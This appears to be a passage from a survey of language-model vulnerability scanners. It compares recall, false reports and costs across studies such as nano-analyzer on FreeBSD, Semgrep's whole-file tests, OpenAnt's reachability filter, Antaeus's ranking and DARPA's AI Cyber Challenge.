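| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | – | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B stopped falsely reporting the bug in the repaired code but missed the real bug once. The review stage may have caused both changes, since it removes candidates, but the prompts and the amount of code also changed, and three runs are too few to separate these effects. "Correct" on the repaired file means only that the scanner did not report this bug. Fort doesn't count the scanner's other reports on that file, so the last column isn't a false-report rate.

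The FreeBSD bug was also fairly easy to find. Fort tried nano-analyzer on 15 vulnerabilities that his company, AISLE, had found in the OpenSSL encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful, and he acknowledges that it would probably miss most of them. He published detailed results for the one it caught most reliably, which GPT-5.4 found in all three runs and GPT-5.4-nano found in one.

Fort argues that scanning any directory that contains the FreeBSD file would give the same result, because the scanner treats each file separately. This is right about the chance of finding the bug, but scanning a larger directory also produces reports on its other files. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent security researcher clearbluejar counted these extra reports by running the scanner on about 50 files, or 20,000 lines, around the same bug. The test used two models that can run on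 a single consumer graphics card.

With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scan produced 157 candidates, and 30 survived the review stage. clearbluejar compared all 30 with the source code and found one real defect, a locking error that could make the program hang. The target wasn't among the 30. Gemma's analysis had dismissed the overflow because of a length check that the code doesn't contain. With GPT-OSS-20B, the scan produced 173 candidates, and 21 survived. The scan reported the target, but the three review rounds rated it uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the scanner dropped it.

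Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the tests, Gemma's scan of the vulnerable file reported the overflow in 17 out of 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20B's review kept the bug in 11 out of 14. The first runs alone would have suggested that neither model could find it. *The History Is the Detector* also found more vulnerabilities by repeating scans. In the ten Pillow scans described earlier, a typical run reported only one of five known vulnerabilities, while the ten runs together reported four.

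Running the scan again doesn't remove the false reports. clearbluejar paid about $12 for all the model calls, including repeats and failed attempts, but reviewing the 30 remaining reports from Gemma's first run would cost $1,500 at $50 each.

clearbluejar then added a reachability stage. For each surviving report, the same model looks for the function's callers, traces the code back to a place where outside data enters, and checks whether an attacker really controls the value in question. This cut Gemma's 30 reports to 5 and GPT-OSS-20B's 21 to 4. Unlike a reachability filter used for selection, it works on reports after the scan.

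There is less evidence that this stage keeps real bugs. The target wasn't among Gemma's 30 reports, so clearbluejar gave it to the filter separately. The filter kept it in all five runs, but this was only one bug, and a clear-cut one. The only real defect among the 30 was the locking error, and clearbluejar doesn't say what happened to it. The five reports that the filter kept are described as code that an attacker can reach but whose inputs are already limited, which suggests that the filter rejected the locking error.

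### Whole files and single functions

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, directly compares large and small inputs. Semgrep tested five models on the FreeBSD bug and on a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's networking code that Mythos had also found. The OpenBSD bug is subtler because it depends on how the program compares numbers that wrap around after reaching their maximum. Semgrep gave each model the whole file eight times and the vulnerable function alone eight times, each time with a simple request to find the vulnerability.

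Semgrep concluded, by a strict standard, that no model correctly found either bug from the whole file. For full marks on the FreeBSD bug, a model had to name the right function in its main finding and mention either the maximum credential size or the 304-byte overflow. The next table uses a looser standard, counting the whole-file runs, out of eight, in which a model named the vulnerable function at all.

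| Model | FreeBSD: main finding | FreeBSD: secondary | OpenBSD: main finding | OpenBSD: secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

A reviewer would normally read the secondary findings too. With those included, Opus named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, and Qwen named the right OpenBSD function in all eight. Naming a function doesn't explain its bug, and the reviewer would first have to deal with a wrong main finding. Even so, the results are considerably better than Semgrep's summary suggests.

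The models did much better when given the function alone. Naming the right function is trivial when the input contains only one, so the details they gave are more informative. Opus and GPT-5.4 both described part of how the FreeBSD bug works in all eight runs. With the whole file, GPT-5.4 had done so twice and Opus never had. Opus also identified at least two of the three conditions behind the OpenBSD bug in every run, after missing the bug completely when given the whole file. Gemini still missed it in all eight runs. Across the five models, there were only four runs in which a model identified all three conditions, and in one of those it concluded that the code was safe.

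Semgrep's staff knew where the bugs were and gave the model the right functions. They showed that a model does better once somebody has found the right function, but they didn't test how often a conventional tool would find it. Semgrep, which sells something similar, still takes the result as support for using such a tool to pick out suspicious code before calling a model.

An audit can also divide up a file without discarding any of it. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test in which the model split the vulnerable file into sections, 42 of them in the FreeBSD case. A separate agent then examined each section and could open other files to check possible bugs. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD bug in all three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it.

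Opus scored 0 out of 8 on OpenBSD in Semgrep's whole-file test and 3 out of 3 in Vidoc's, where agents still covered the whole file but in smaller units. The smaller units may not be the only reason for the improvement, since Vidoc's agents also had access to the rest of the code. In Fort's test, GPT-5.4 was given a whole file and found the FreeBSD bug in three out of three runs when it had a briefing and prompts written for memory errors. Semgrep's bare prompt therefore probably contributed to its poor whole-file results, along with the length of the file.

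Dividing the file costs more. Vidoc Security reports less than $30 per file, so clearbluejar's 50 files could cost up to $1,500 at that rate. Vidoc doesn't count false reports. If each of the 42 agents had a 5% chance of producing one, they would produce about two on average for the FreeBSD file alone. Vidoc sells security tools that depend on models, so it has an interest in showing that public models can do this work.

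The extra code in the previous tests was mostly unrelated to the bug. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether related code helps. For 509 known vulnerabilities that involve more than one function, they gave four models the vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. The extra code generally didn't help, though they had expected it to, and it nearly doubled the number of tokens. GPT-4.1 Mini labelled 74% of the functions vulnerable when it saw them alone, but only 54% when it also saw the functions they call. GPT-5 Mini dropped from 88% to 77% when it also saw the callers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled more than 95% of the functions vulnerable in all three conditions.

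Every function in that test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the extra code distracted the two GPT models or made them more cautious about all code, including safe code. Lira and colleagues checked a sample of the explanations and found that Haiku correctly identified and explained the bug in 93.6% of them, so it wasn't flagging functions blindly. But Fort's results on the repaired function show that a model can explain a bug convincingly and repeat much of that explanation after the bug is fixed. A similar test on repaired functions would show whether callers and called functions help a model rule out false reports, which is where one would expect them to help most.

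### When the tester has already picked the file

In the cost model's terms, most of these tests measure r, the share of bugs that a model reports in the code it reads. The code they use always contains the bug, which fixes g, the capture rate, at 100%, so they can't show how many bugs selection would lose. They do suggest how accurate selection would have to be. On Heelan's figures, giving o3 one selected command would find the Kerberos bug more often than giving it all of them, provided the selector picked the right command more than one time in eight. That seems achievable, but Heelan didn't test a selector. Scanning every command separately would also avoid giving o3 all the code at once, but it would take more model calls and probably produce more false reports.

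In *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, Becker and Martin (2026), of the security company Theori, make a similar criticism of Fort's first test. They argue that recognising a bug in an isolated function is the easy part, while finding the function and discarding false reports are hard. Their scanner, Xint Code, searched larger areas, such as 29,000 lines of OpenBSD networking code, for four of Mythos's published bugs and chose what to examine. It found three and probably the fourth. It also reported twelve other vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not published.

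This is a harder test than supplying the right function or file, but Becker and Martin ran the scanner only on the parts of each project where Anthropic had found something. They don't publish the cost or the number of false reports, so their results can't show whether the scanner's internal selection saved money or review time.

Most of these tests also involve only one or two bugs, and the models are no longer the newest. The closest to a larger repeat with newer models is *HoF-Bench*, which AISLE published in July 2026. It uses a scanner modelled on nano-analyzer and 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in eight projects. *HoF-Bench* tested ten inexpensive models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 over four runs. GPT-5.4-nano found at most 47 over four runs, though it had found the FreeBSD bug in two of three. This is another sign that the FreeBSD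 bug was easier than most.

Models had the most trouble with C code. With the briefing stage turned on, the median model found 31% of the vulnerabilities in C, compared with 63% in PHP and 81% in JavaScript. *HoF-Bench* also found that models missed more bugs when the target files were longer, even among the C projects. This fits Heelan's result but is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because longer files may also contain more complicated bugs. Heelan kept the bug the same and changed only the code around it.

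The briefings added little to recall. Across all models, successful searches rose from 493 to 514 out of 950, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Distinct reports rose from 1,664 to 2,088, so a reviewer would have to read 4.1 reports for each known vulnerability found, up from 3.4.

Those ratios would probably be much higher in a full scan, though they look manageable compared with clearbluejar's 30 reports. *HoF-Bench* scans only files connected with a known vulnerability. Each task names between one and seven target files, and *HoF-Bench* calls this "a substantial localization oracle". In a full scan, most files contain no vulnerability and can add only false reports. The benchmark can't show how much they would raise the number of reports per bug.

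*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (September 2026) removes this help. It gives an agent a whole repository and a description of the type of weakness to look for, but no file name or other clue to its location. The task is still difficult for current systems, and their results dropped substantially as repositories got larger and the relevant code more spread out. Real audits are harder in one respect, because nobody knows in advance which type of weakness is present.

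An agent that explores a repository freely selects its own targets, because it decides which files to open. Its poor results in large repositories could mean that it needs a better ranking of where to look. They could equally be a reason to start a separate run on every file, as Carlini did with the Linux kernel, so that the agent's early choices don't leave files unread. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need to give the same model the same repositories and budget, once with a ranking and once with a separate run on every file, and count the false reports as well as the known bugs found.

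## Evaluations of complete tools across many projects

In evaluations that run a complete tool over whole projects, as in a real audit, the selection stage can miss bugs and code without known bugs can produce false reports. Few of these evaluations compare selection with no selection on the same code. The evaluation of Antaeus made this comparison for two coding agents. The evaluation of OpenAnt, which filters code by reachability, gives a calculated cost for a scan without the filter, but no such scan was run. Other studies compare tools that differ in many ways, so their results are better evidence about the burden of false reports than about selection.

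### Eleven tools on 24 projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared five research tools that use a language model, four conventional static analysis tools, and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They tested the tools on 265 known vulnerabilities and on the current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, searching each for one type of bug.

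The tools choose code in different ways. RepoAudit, a research tool for C and C++, starts from every place where a given type of bug could begin and uses a model to trace the data from function to function. IRIS, which works on Java, uses a model to identify which of the functions a project defines or imports could bring in outside data and which could be dangerous for that data to reach. CodeQL then searches for paths between the two, and a model checks them. The coding agents receive a prompt and choose what to read.

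Li and colleagues counted warnings for the 24 current projects and had Codex label up to 300 per tool and project as real or false. They checked 621 of the labels by hand and found 94% correct. The table shows their results for four tools and the costs per real warning, calculated from their figures. The last column adds $50 for reviewing each warning, as in the invented example.

| Tool and model | Projects | Model cost per project | Warnings | Probably real | Model cost per real warning | Including review |
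|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 24 | $5.38 | 44 | 35 | $3.69 | $67 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | $9.67 | 131 | 28 | $8.29 | $242 |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | 12 | $2.02 | 268 | 57 | $0.43 | $236 |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 9 | $85.15 | 453 | about 21 | about $37 | about $1,100 |
| RepoAudit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | $172.77 | 489 | about 37 | about $42 | about $700 |

Each real warning from Claude Code cost more than twice as much as one from Codex, and the gap is wider when review costs are included. Claude Code's warnings cost less on average, at $1.77 compared with $2.93, but only about one in five was real, compared with four in five for Codex. Codex made 32 tool calls for every warning it reported, and Claude Code made 21. Li and colleagues think Codex's extra checking helps explain why it raised fewer false alarms.

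Using Codex to grade its own warnings is a weakness, but people presumably checked all 44 of those grades. The manual check covered up to five warnings labeled real and five labeled false for each tool in each project, and Codex never had more than five of either in a project.

IRIS had by far the lowest model cost per real warning. All 57 of its real warnings came from three projects that Li and colleagues searched for path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the permitted directory. In the same three projects, Codex used the same model and produced seven warnings, five of them real. Several IRIS warnings may describe the same flaw, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Codex missed some flaws.

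The known vulnerabilities gave the opposite result. Codex found 37 of 49 path traversal flaws, and IRIS found 23. The models may have seen public descriptions of these older flaws in training, which could have helped Codex more than IRIS, although Li and colleagues found no sign in the sessions that the agents relied on such knowledge.

### Why RepoAudit cost so much

In the 2025 paper that introduced RepoAudit, Guo and colleagues reported an average cost of $2.54 per project, using the same Claude model. Li and colleagues' average of $172.77 is 68 times as high.

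One project accounts for much of the difference, having cost $1,247.66, or 80% of the total for all nine. The other eight averaged about $38, still 15 times Guo and colleagues' figure. Li and colleagues set no limit on tokens or money, and their nine projects averaged about a million lines of code. RepoAudit's cost grows with the number of places where a search can start and the number of functions it follows from each, so large projects can be expensive, as its developers confirmed to Li and colleagues. Project size probably accounts for most of the remaining gap, but nobody has run both sets of projects under the same settings to check.

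A newer model halved the average cost to $85.15 but barely improved recall. RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found 2 of 110 known C and C++ bugs, while Codex found 66 with the same model. RepoAudit's list of functions that reserve or release memory covers only common ones, and many projects write their own. When Li and colleagues supplied each project's own functions, RepoAudit's recall on memory leaks rose from 0 to 48%. The model can't find a bug if the search doesn't start in the right place, so switching to a better model will help little until someone fixes the starting points.

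### What the agents didn't read

The two coding agents were cheap partly because they read only a small part of the larger projects. Codex never used more than 6 million input tokens on one project. Keycloak, a login server, has about 6 million lines of code, or roughly 50 million tokens at the ratio of tokens per line in Heelan's test. Codex therefore read at most about an eighth of Keycloak, and probably less, since its input count includes repeated input.

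Codex and Claude Code missed known bugs mostly because they didn't look in the right place. Codex missed 44 of the 110 known C and C++ bugs. In 40 of those cases, it failed to recognise a relevant function or didn't examine the place where the program calls it. The same reasons explain 40 of Claude Code's 45 misses. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for the names of functions that allocate memory, but they missed a leak because neither picked out the project's own function for allocating a message.

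A list of such functions raised Codex's recall on memory leaks from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The list directs the agent to these functions, but the agent can still read all the code. This list was perfect for the purpose, but an auditor would have to produce one with another tool or model, which might leave out some functions.

Conventional static analysis would have made a poor selection stage for these bugs. CodeQL's standard rules flagged 15 of the 110 known C and C++ bugs, and Semgrep's public rules flagged none, so keeping only the code they flagged would have limited recall to 14% with CodeQL and zero with Semgrep. These figures may understate a filter's recall, because a filter needs only to keep the right function, which is easier than flagging the exact bug. Still, they are a serious problem for Semgrep's suggestion that a conventional tool should pick out suspicious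 code for a model.

A rule can also select far too many targets. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about one type of bug in gpac, a multimedia project. Of these, 4,827 came from functions that, by the project's convention, never return a null pointer. At Slice's cost of 19 cents per case, sending all 6,345 to a model would cost about $1,200.

Recall was much lower when agents had to look for any serious flaw. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 371 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities published between January and April 2026. Codex with GPT-5.4 produced a working exploit for 1.1% of them. This rose to 6.2% when Codex was given a "playbook", a long set of audit instructions that agents had written and revised after attempts on 813 older vulnerabilities.

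Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanner, matched 9.2% of the known vulnerabilities, and the best playbook matched 11.3% with the open-weight model GLM5.1. The agents in Li and colleagues' tests knew which type of bug to look for, which probably explains much of the difference. The newer vulnerabilities were also less likely to appear in the models' training data. A playbook covers where to look first, how to test a suspicion and what evidence to require, so selection can't explain all of the improvement.

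### OpenAnt and the $23,700 estimate

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a tool that narrows the code in stages. A parser lists every function and builds a call graph. A reachability filter finds entry points and keeps only the functions reachable from them. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 then explores the code around each remaining function and classifies how exposed it is. Claude Opus 4 looks for vulnerabilities in the exposed functions, then role-plays a remote attacker trying to exploit them. Finally, Sonnet writes a test for each surviving candidate and runs it in an isolated container.

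The OpenAnt evaluation covered eight projects. The table shows the totals and two very different cases: the OpenSSL encryption library and Flowise, a web platform for building workflows with language models.

| Stage | All eight projects | OpenSSL | Flowise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in the code | 64,132 | 15,232 | 3,564 |
| Reachable from an entry point | 2,281 | 390 | 303 |
| Exposed, according to a model | 586 | 49 | 160 |
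| Flagged as vulnerable | 376 | 28 | 129 |
| Confirmed by a model | 190 | 3 | 85 |
| Reproduced by a generated test | 144 | 1 | 64 |
| Total cost | $1,461 | $443 | $229 |

OpenAnt cost about $10 for each of the 144 vulnerabilities it reproduced. A failed test doesn't prove that a candidate is false, because the test program may need other software or precise timing. A successful test is better evidence than a model's opinion, but a model also wrote the tests, and nobody intervened during the run. The 144 reproduced vulnerabilities are therefore not equivalent to bugs that maintainers have accepted.

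Korda and Evron say that the same analysis would have cost about $23,700 without the reachability filter. They multiplied the median cost of the exposure stage by the number of functions (64,132), which implies a median of about 37 cents per function. The estimate leaves out the later stages, and using the mean of about 47 cents would raise it to about $30,000. But the agent might take less time to classify code that no entry point leads to, which would lower the cost. Korda and Evron also say that filtering cuts the total cost by more than 96%. The filter removed 96% of the functions, but the cost with filtering, $1,461, is 94% less than $23,700.

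A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes an expensive agent run on every function. A single-pass read is much cheaper. Armillotta and colleagues paid about $40 to have Claude Opus 4.7 read 6,112 functions one at a time, about two-thirds of a cent each. At that rate, reading all 64,132 functions would cost about $420, less than OpenAnt cost with its filter.

The difficulty would be reviewing the reports. Those 6,112 reads produced about 2,000 reports that matched no known bug. At the same rate, OpenAnt's eight projects would produce about 21,000, which would cost just over $1 million to review at $50 each. Ordinary code might produce fewer reports than the security-related functions in that test, but the number could also be higher, since Liu and Böhme's tool produced about six reports per function when it read vulnerable functions. OpenAnt's filter is useful mainly because it avoids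 this review work, a benefit that the $23,700 estimate doesn't include.

### What the filter may have thrown away

Korda and Evron didn't scan the 61,851 functions that the filter discarded, so they can't say how many bugs it lost. Scanning a random sample of 2,000 would cost about $740 at their median rate. The sample would show if the filter lost many bugs, but it could not show that the filter lost very few. Even if OpenAnt found no bugs in the sample, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 90 discarded functions with bugs that OpenAnt could find.

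Testing on known bugs would give a clearer answer. Korda and Evron argue against this because models may have seen published vulnerabilities in training, and because many fall outside the types of flaw that OpenAnt is designed to find. The first objection is reasonable for the later stages, but it doesn't apply to the reachability filter, which doesn't use a model. Anyone could run the filter on old versions of these projects without using any tokens, and count how many functions with known vulnerabilities of the relevant types it keeps.

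OpenSSL is where I would most expect problems, since the filter kept only 2.6% of its functions.

 

The rules Korda and Evron describe recognise entry points by signs such as a web framework's route markers, names like "request.args", and code that handles command-line arguments or reads files. These signs suit web applications, but a C library usually receives outside data through functions that other programs call, and a parser for certificates or network messages may show none of them. C programs also often call functions through stored pointers, and a call graph built from the syntax alone can easily miss those calls.

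The simulated attacker also fits OpenSSL poorly. The model has to attack through a browser, without access to the server. That limit is sensible for Flowise, where 85 of 129 flagged functions survived this stage. Only 3 of 28 survived in OpenSSL, an encryption library that an attacker can reach with malformed network messages, without a browser. Korda and Evron attribute the few findings in OpenSSL and in Rails, a web framework, to mature code. They may be right, but a filter that discards the vulnerable functions would also produce few findings. AISLE's 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities would make a good first test of the filter.

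### Antaeus with and without its ranking

Antaeus ranks functions without showing the model their bodies, so the model can compare far more of them than if it had to read their code. In the libvirt example, the function's name alone shows that it sets a timeout, which is a reason to check who may call it. Antaeus kept that function and found the missing check in all three runs.

Before the ranking, keyword filters had removed 88% of the files in the search for access-control flaws and 77% in the search for information leaks, leaving 186,859 functions to rank. Armillotta and colleagues acknowledge that both the filtering and the ranking can miss code whose importance isn't clear from its names or structure.

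Antaeus was not run without the ranking. At the same cost per function, that would cost about $16,200 instead of $530 and produce about 53,000 unmatched reports. This extrapolation is similar to OpenAnt's, but has a firmer basis in one respect, because the ranking is known to have kept all 35 vulnerable functions.

They did, however, run coding agents on the same repositories with and without the ranked list. They counted a bug as found if at least one of three runs reported it, but averaged the unmatched reports over the runs. To make the two counts easier to compare, the table gives averages per run calculated from their results for each bug.

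| Method | Bugs found in any run, of 35 | Bugs found per run | Unmatched reports per run | Unmatched reports per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 agent, no ranking | 5 | 2.3 | 410 | 176 |
| Opus 4.7 agent, with ranking | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 | 167 |
| Opus 4.8 agent, no ranking | 7 | 4.0 | 240 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8 agent, with ranking | 9 | 3.7 | 598 | 163 |
| Opus 4.7, each ranked function alone | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 | 274 |
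| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 | 100 |

The ranking helped the Opus 4.7 agent, which found almost three times as many bugs per run with about the same number of unmatched reports per bug. With Opus 4.8, the ranking made little difference to the number of bugs found per run and more than doubled the unmatched reports. Codex with GPT-5.4 found none of the 35 bugs with or without the ranking. The benefit of a ranking may therefore shrink as models get better at choosing what to read, but two versions of one model and 35 bugs are weak evidence for a trend.

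Armillotta and colleagues observe that the agents still examined only some of the functions on the list, while Antaeus makes a separate call for each one. Even the plain single-function reads, which had the same list but no other context, found more bugs per run than either agent. This suggests that an auditor who has a good ranking should read every function it selects rather than let an agent choose among them.

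Most of Antaeus's remaining advantage comes from the context it provides. Without the definitions and called functions it adds to each prompt, it found 13 bugs instead of 20. Without its summary of the whole project, it found 11. Training data probably doesn't explain the results, since Antaeus found 57% of both the vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' training data ended (4 of 7) and the older ones (16 of 28).

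### When an earlier stage says that code is safe

A first stage can also affect the next one by passing on its conclusions. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models treat such conclusions, using pairs of C and C++ functions from before and after a repair. Their static analysis tool produced notes listing the risky operations in each function, the checks that protected them, and the checks that seemed to be missing. They then falsified some of the notes, either listing a missing check as present in the vulnerable function (a false assurance) or listing a check as missing from the repaired one when it was there (a false alarm). The code given to the model was enough to disprove either claim.

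True notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Two other models dropped by 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

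The models' answers suggest that this happens because a model tends to look for a check, and find it, when told that it is missing, but often accepts the claim when told that the check is present. For example, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim, it rejected about three-quarters of both kinds, so it could usually spot the false assurances but hadn't checked them.

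Warning the model in the prompt didn't reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on one set of functions but by only 8 on another, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate call, then telling the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better, though it doubles the number of calls. On new functions, this method raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by only 6 points, which could also be chance.

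Liu and Gao tested single functions with notes they had deliberately altered, so the size of the effect in a full audit is unknown. Their results suggest that a deep scan will often correct a selection stage that wrongly marks a function as suspicious, but may repeat the mistake if the stage wrongly calls a function safe. Discarding the function is worse, since deepseek-chat still recognised 64% of the vulnerable functions despite false assurances, and would have recognised none if a filter had removed them. This favours using selection to decide the order of the scan where the budget allows, and telling the model which places to examine without giving it reasons to think other places are safe.

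### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of complete systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest competition of its kind to date. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the final had three unscored practice rounds followed by one scored round. The organisers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

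DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the organisers planted 70 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists together found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. The presentation gives the share of planted bugs found as 77%, or 54 out of 70. DARPA's results page gives 86% because it uses a smaller denominator; ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* counts 54 bugs found in 63 challenges.

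The often-quoted cost of $152 is the average per successful task, not per bug. A task could be a proof that a bug exists, a repair, an assessment of a static analysis report, or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed at tasks involving the same bug. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different bugs they found, planted and real. That figure includes repairs and seven teams searching the same code, so a single team might pay much less per bug. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports a cost of $181 per point and more than 100,000 model requests, but points can't be converted into a number of bugs either.

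Language models accounted for $82,000 of the total and computing for the other 77%, which suggests that running and testing programs cost much more than having models read them. A successful proof also makes review easier, because anyone can run it to see whether the bug is real. The organisers still checked the repairs by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

The competition's rules included a form of selection. In "full mode", a system had to search a whole project, while in "delta mode" it analysed a change to the code. Comparing the two could show how much a smaller search area helps, if the bugs were equally difficult. But the overall results combine both modes and seven systems with different designs (Trail of Bits, *AIxCC finals*, 2025), so they can't show whether selecting code first helped.

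A team could probably have afforded to have a model read all the code once, even including the cost of the output. At the ratio in Heelan's test, 54 million lines come to about 450 million tokens. Reading them once at $3 per million input tokens, the price in Li and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would cost about $1,350. The teams spent an average of $11,700 each on models. After reading all the code, a team would still have had to work out which of the resulting candidates it could prove.

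## Field scans that read every file

In the first half of 2026, several teams used language models to search whole codebases without ranking the files first. A finalist in DARPA's competition could probably have afforded to do the same. The teams were looking for unknown bugs, so they can't say what share of the existing bugs they found. But they published their costs, and some reported what happened to the candidate bugs afterwards.

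### The argument for coverage

Fort argues that the number of bugs a search finds depends on how well the model reasons about each piece of code and how much code it can read within the budget. If an expensive model starts with the files ranked most likely to contain bugs, it may never read the rest. A cheap model can read every file, so it won't skip a buggy one because of a ranking mistake. Fort expects a thousand adequate readers to find bugs that one brilliant reader misses by reading only selected code.

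Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *REVELIO* that the first read should produce too many candidates rather than too few. A false candidate does little harm if a later stage can test it, but a bug missed on the first read never reaches that stage. They also cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, as a reason to use more computing instead of handmade rules about where to look.

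Both arguments depend on reading being cheap and on having a way to sort the candidates, which turned out to be the harder condition to meet.

### The FreeBSD kernel for under $100

In April 2026, Fort ran nano-analyzer on the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours and used GPT-5.4-nano as its only model. All of that weekend's model calls, including those for a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and tests of six models on known bugs, cost under $100.

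At the ratio of tokens to lines in Heelan's test, the FreeBSD code comes to about 62 million tokens. Reading it once would cost about $12, and the scanner reads each file at least twice. That leaves at most $75 for everything else, enough for 60 million output tokens. Even if Fort had spent nothing on OpenBSD or the tests, the model could have generated only about 1,700 tokens per file, so it can't have reasoned at length about most of them.

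Fort's scan also skipped files whose extensions suggested they contained no code, and files too long for a small model to handle comfortably. He doesn't say how many were too long. The length limit is a form of target selection, and a poor one, because long files have more room for bugs.

Hundreds of candidates remained after the scanner's own review stage. Fort sorted them by confidence score and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, so he still used ranking, but after the scan instead of before it. If "hundreds" means at least 200, he examined no more than a fifth of the candidates. He didn't report checking a random sample of the others, so nobody knows how many real bugs they contain. He acknowledges that the review stage, run by the same tiny model, also rejects some real bugs.

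Fort considers 30 to 40 reports manageable for a whole kernel, and that is probably right. At $50 per report, the rate in the invented example, reviewing 40 reports would cost $2,000, at least 20 times the model bill. Reviewing 300 would cost $15,000.

The number of reports from such a scan is hard to predict. In clearbluejar's test of the same scanner, 30 candidates survived from about 50 files, a rate that would give 21,000 for the whole FreeBSD kernel. That is at least 20 times Fort's "hundreds", though clearbluejar used a different model and chose files around a known network bug, which probably look more suspicious than the average kernel file.

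Fort describes three of the bugs he reported. Two were in the network file server's login code, close to the bug Mythos had found. He lists both as confirmed, but by his own account the FreeBSD maintainer Rick Macklem had confirmed only the first, a missing fix for a calculation whose result C leaves undefined. The second was a timing error that could let the kernel write outside a buffer. The third was a roughly 26-year-old memory error in networking code. AISLE reproduced it with a sanitizer, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity when Fort published his results.

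The 26-year-old bug is good evidence for scanning every file. When Fort gave the same file to six models, each found the bug in at least two of three runs. Evidently, an unexceptional model could find it if it read the right file. But GPT-5.4-nano had already found the bug, so it was likely to be easy for other models too.

AISLE later announced several critical FreeBSD vulnerabilities, which it had reported on 14 April and FreeBSD fixed in its 29 April release. One was more than 20 years old and let any machine on the same local network run commands. AISLE credits these discoveries to its full commercial system, which uses several models, and doesn't say whether the 26-year-old bug is one of the vulnerabilities it announced. The discoveries can't be counted as results of the $100 scan, whose clearest public result is the one bug that Macklem confirmed.

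### Testing candidates with a sanitizer

Hou and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built Revelio, a tool that tests candidate vulnerabilities automatically. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, first summarises each C or C++ file, then rereads it several times, looking for unchecked arguments, features that interact badly and errors within single functions. The tool removes duplicates and implausible candidates, then ranks the rest by whether a test program can reach the code, how severe the bug would be and how confident the model is.

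Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, tries up to five times to write an input that triggers each of the highest-ranked candidate bugs. Revelio reports a bug only if a sanitizer detects the error again in a fresh run. This removes most doubt about whether a reported bug exists, but it limits the tool to memory errors in programs it can build and run.

Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven randomly chosen projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $300, or $16 each. Maintainers of four projects fixed ten of the vulnerabilities within about two weeks, and the other three projects hadn't responded. The team's earlier blog post, *Revelio*, reports the same total cost and number of findings, but across nine projects, and says manual checks had confirmed 14 of the findings. It also gives a different range of costs per project,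 so the paper may describe a revised set of runs.

The paper reports no false positives, but people still had to decide which errors mattered. Hou and colleagues set aside 16 null-pointer crashes, which they reported as ordinary bugs, as well as memory leaks and other minor problems. They estimate that about half of the 19 vulnerabilities are probably low-severity.

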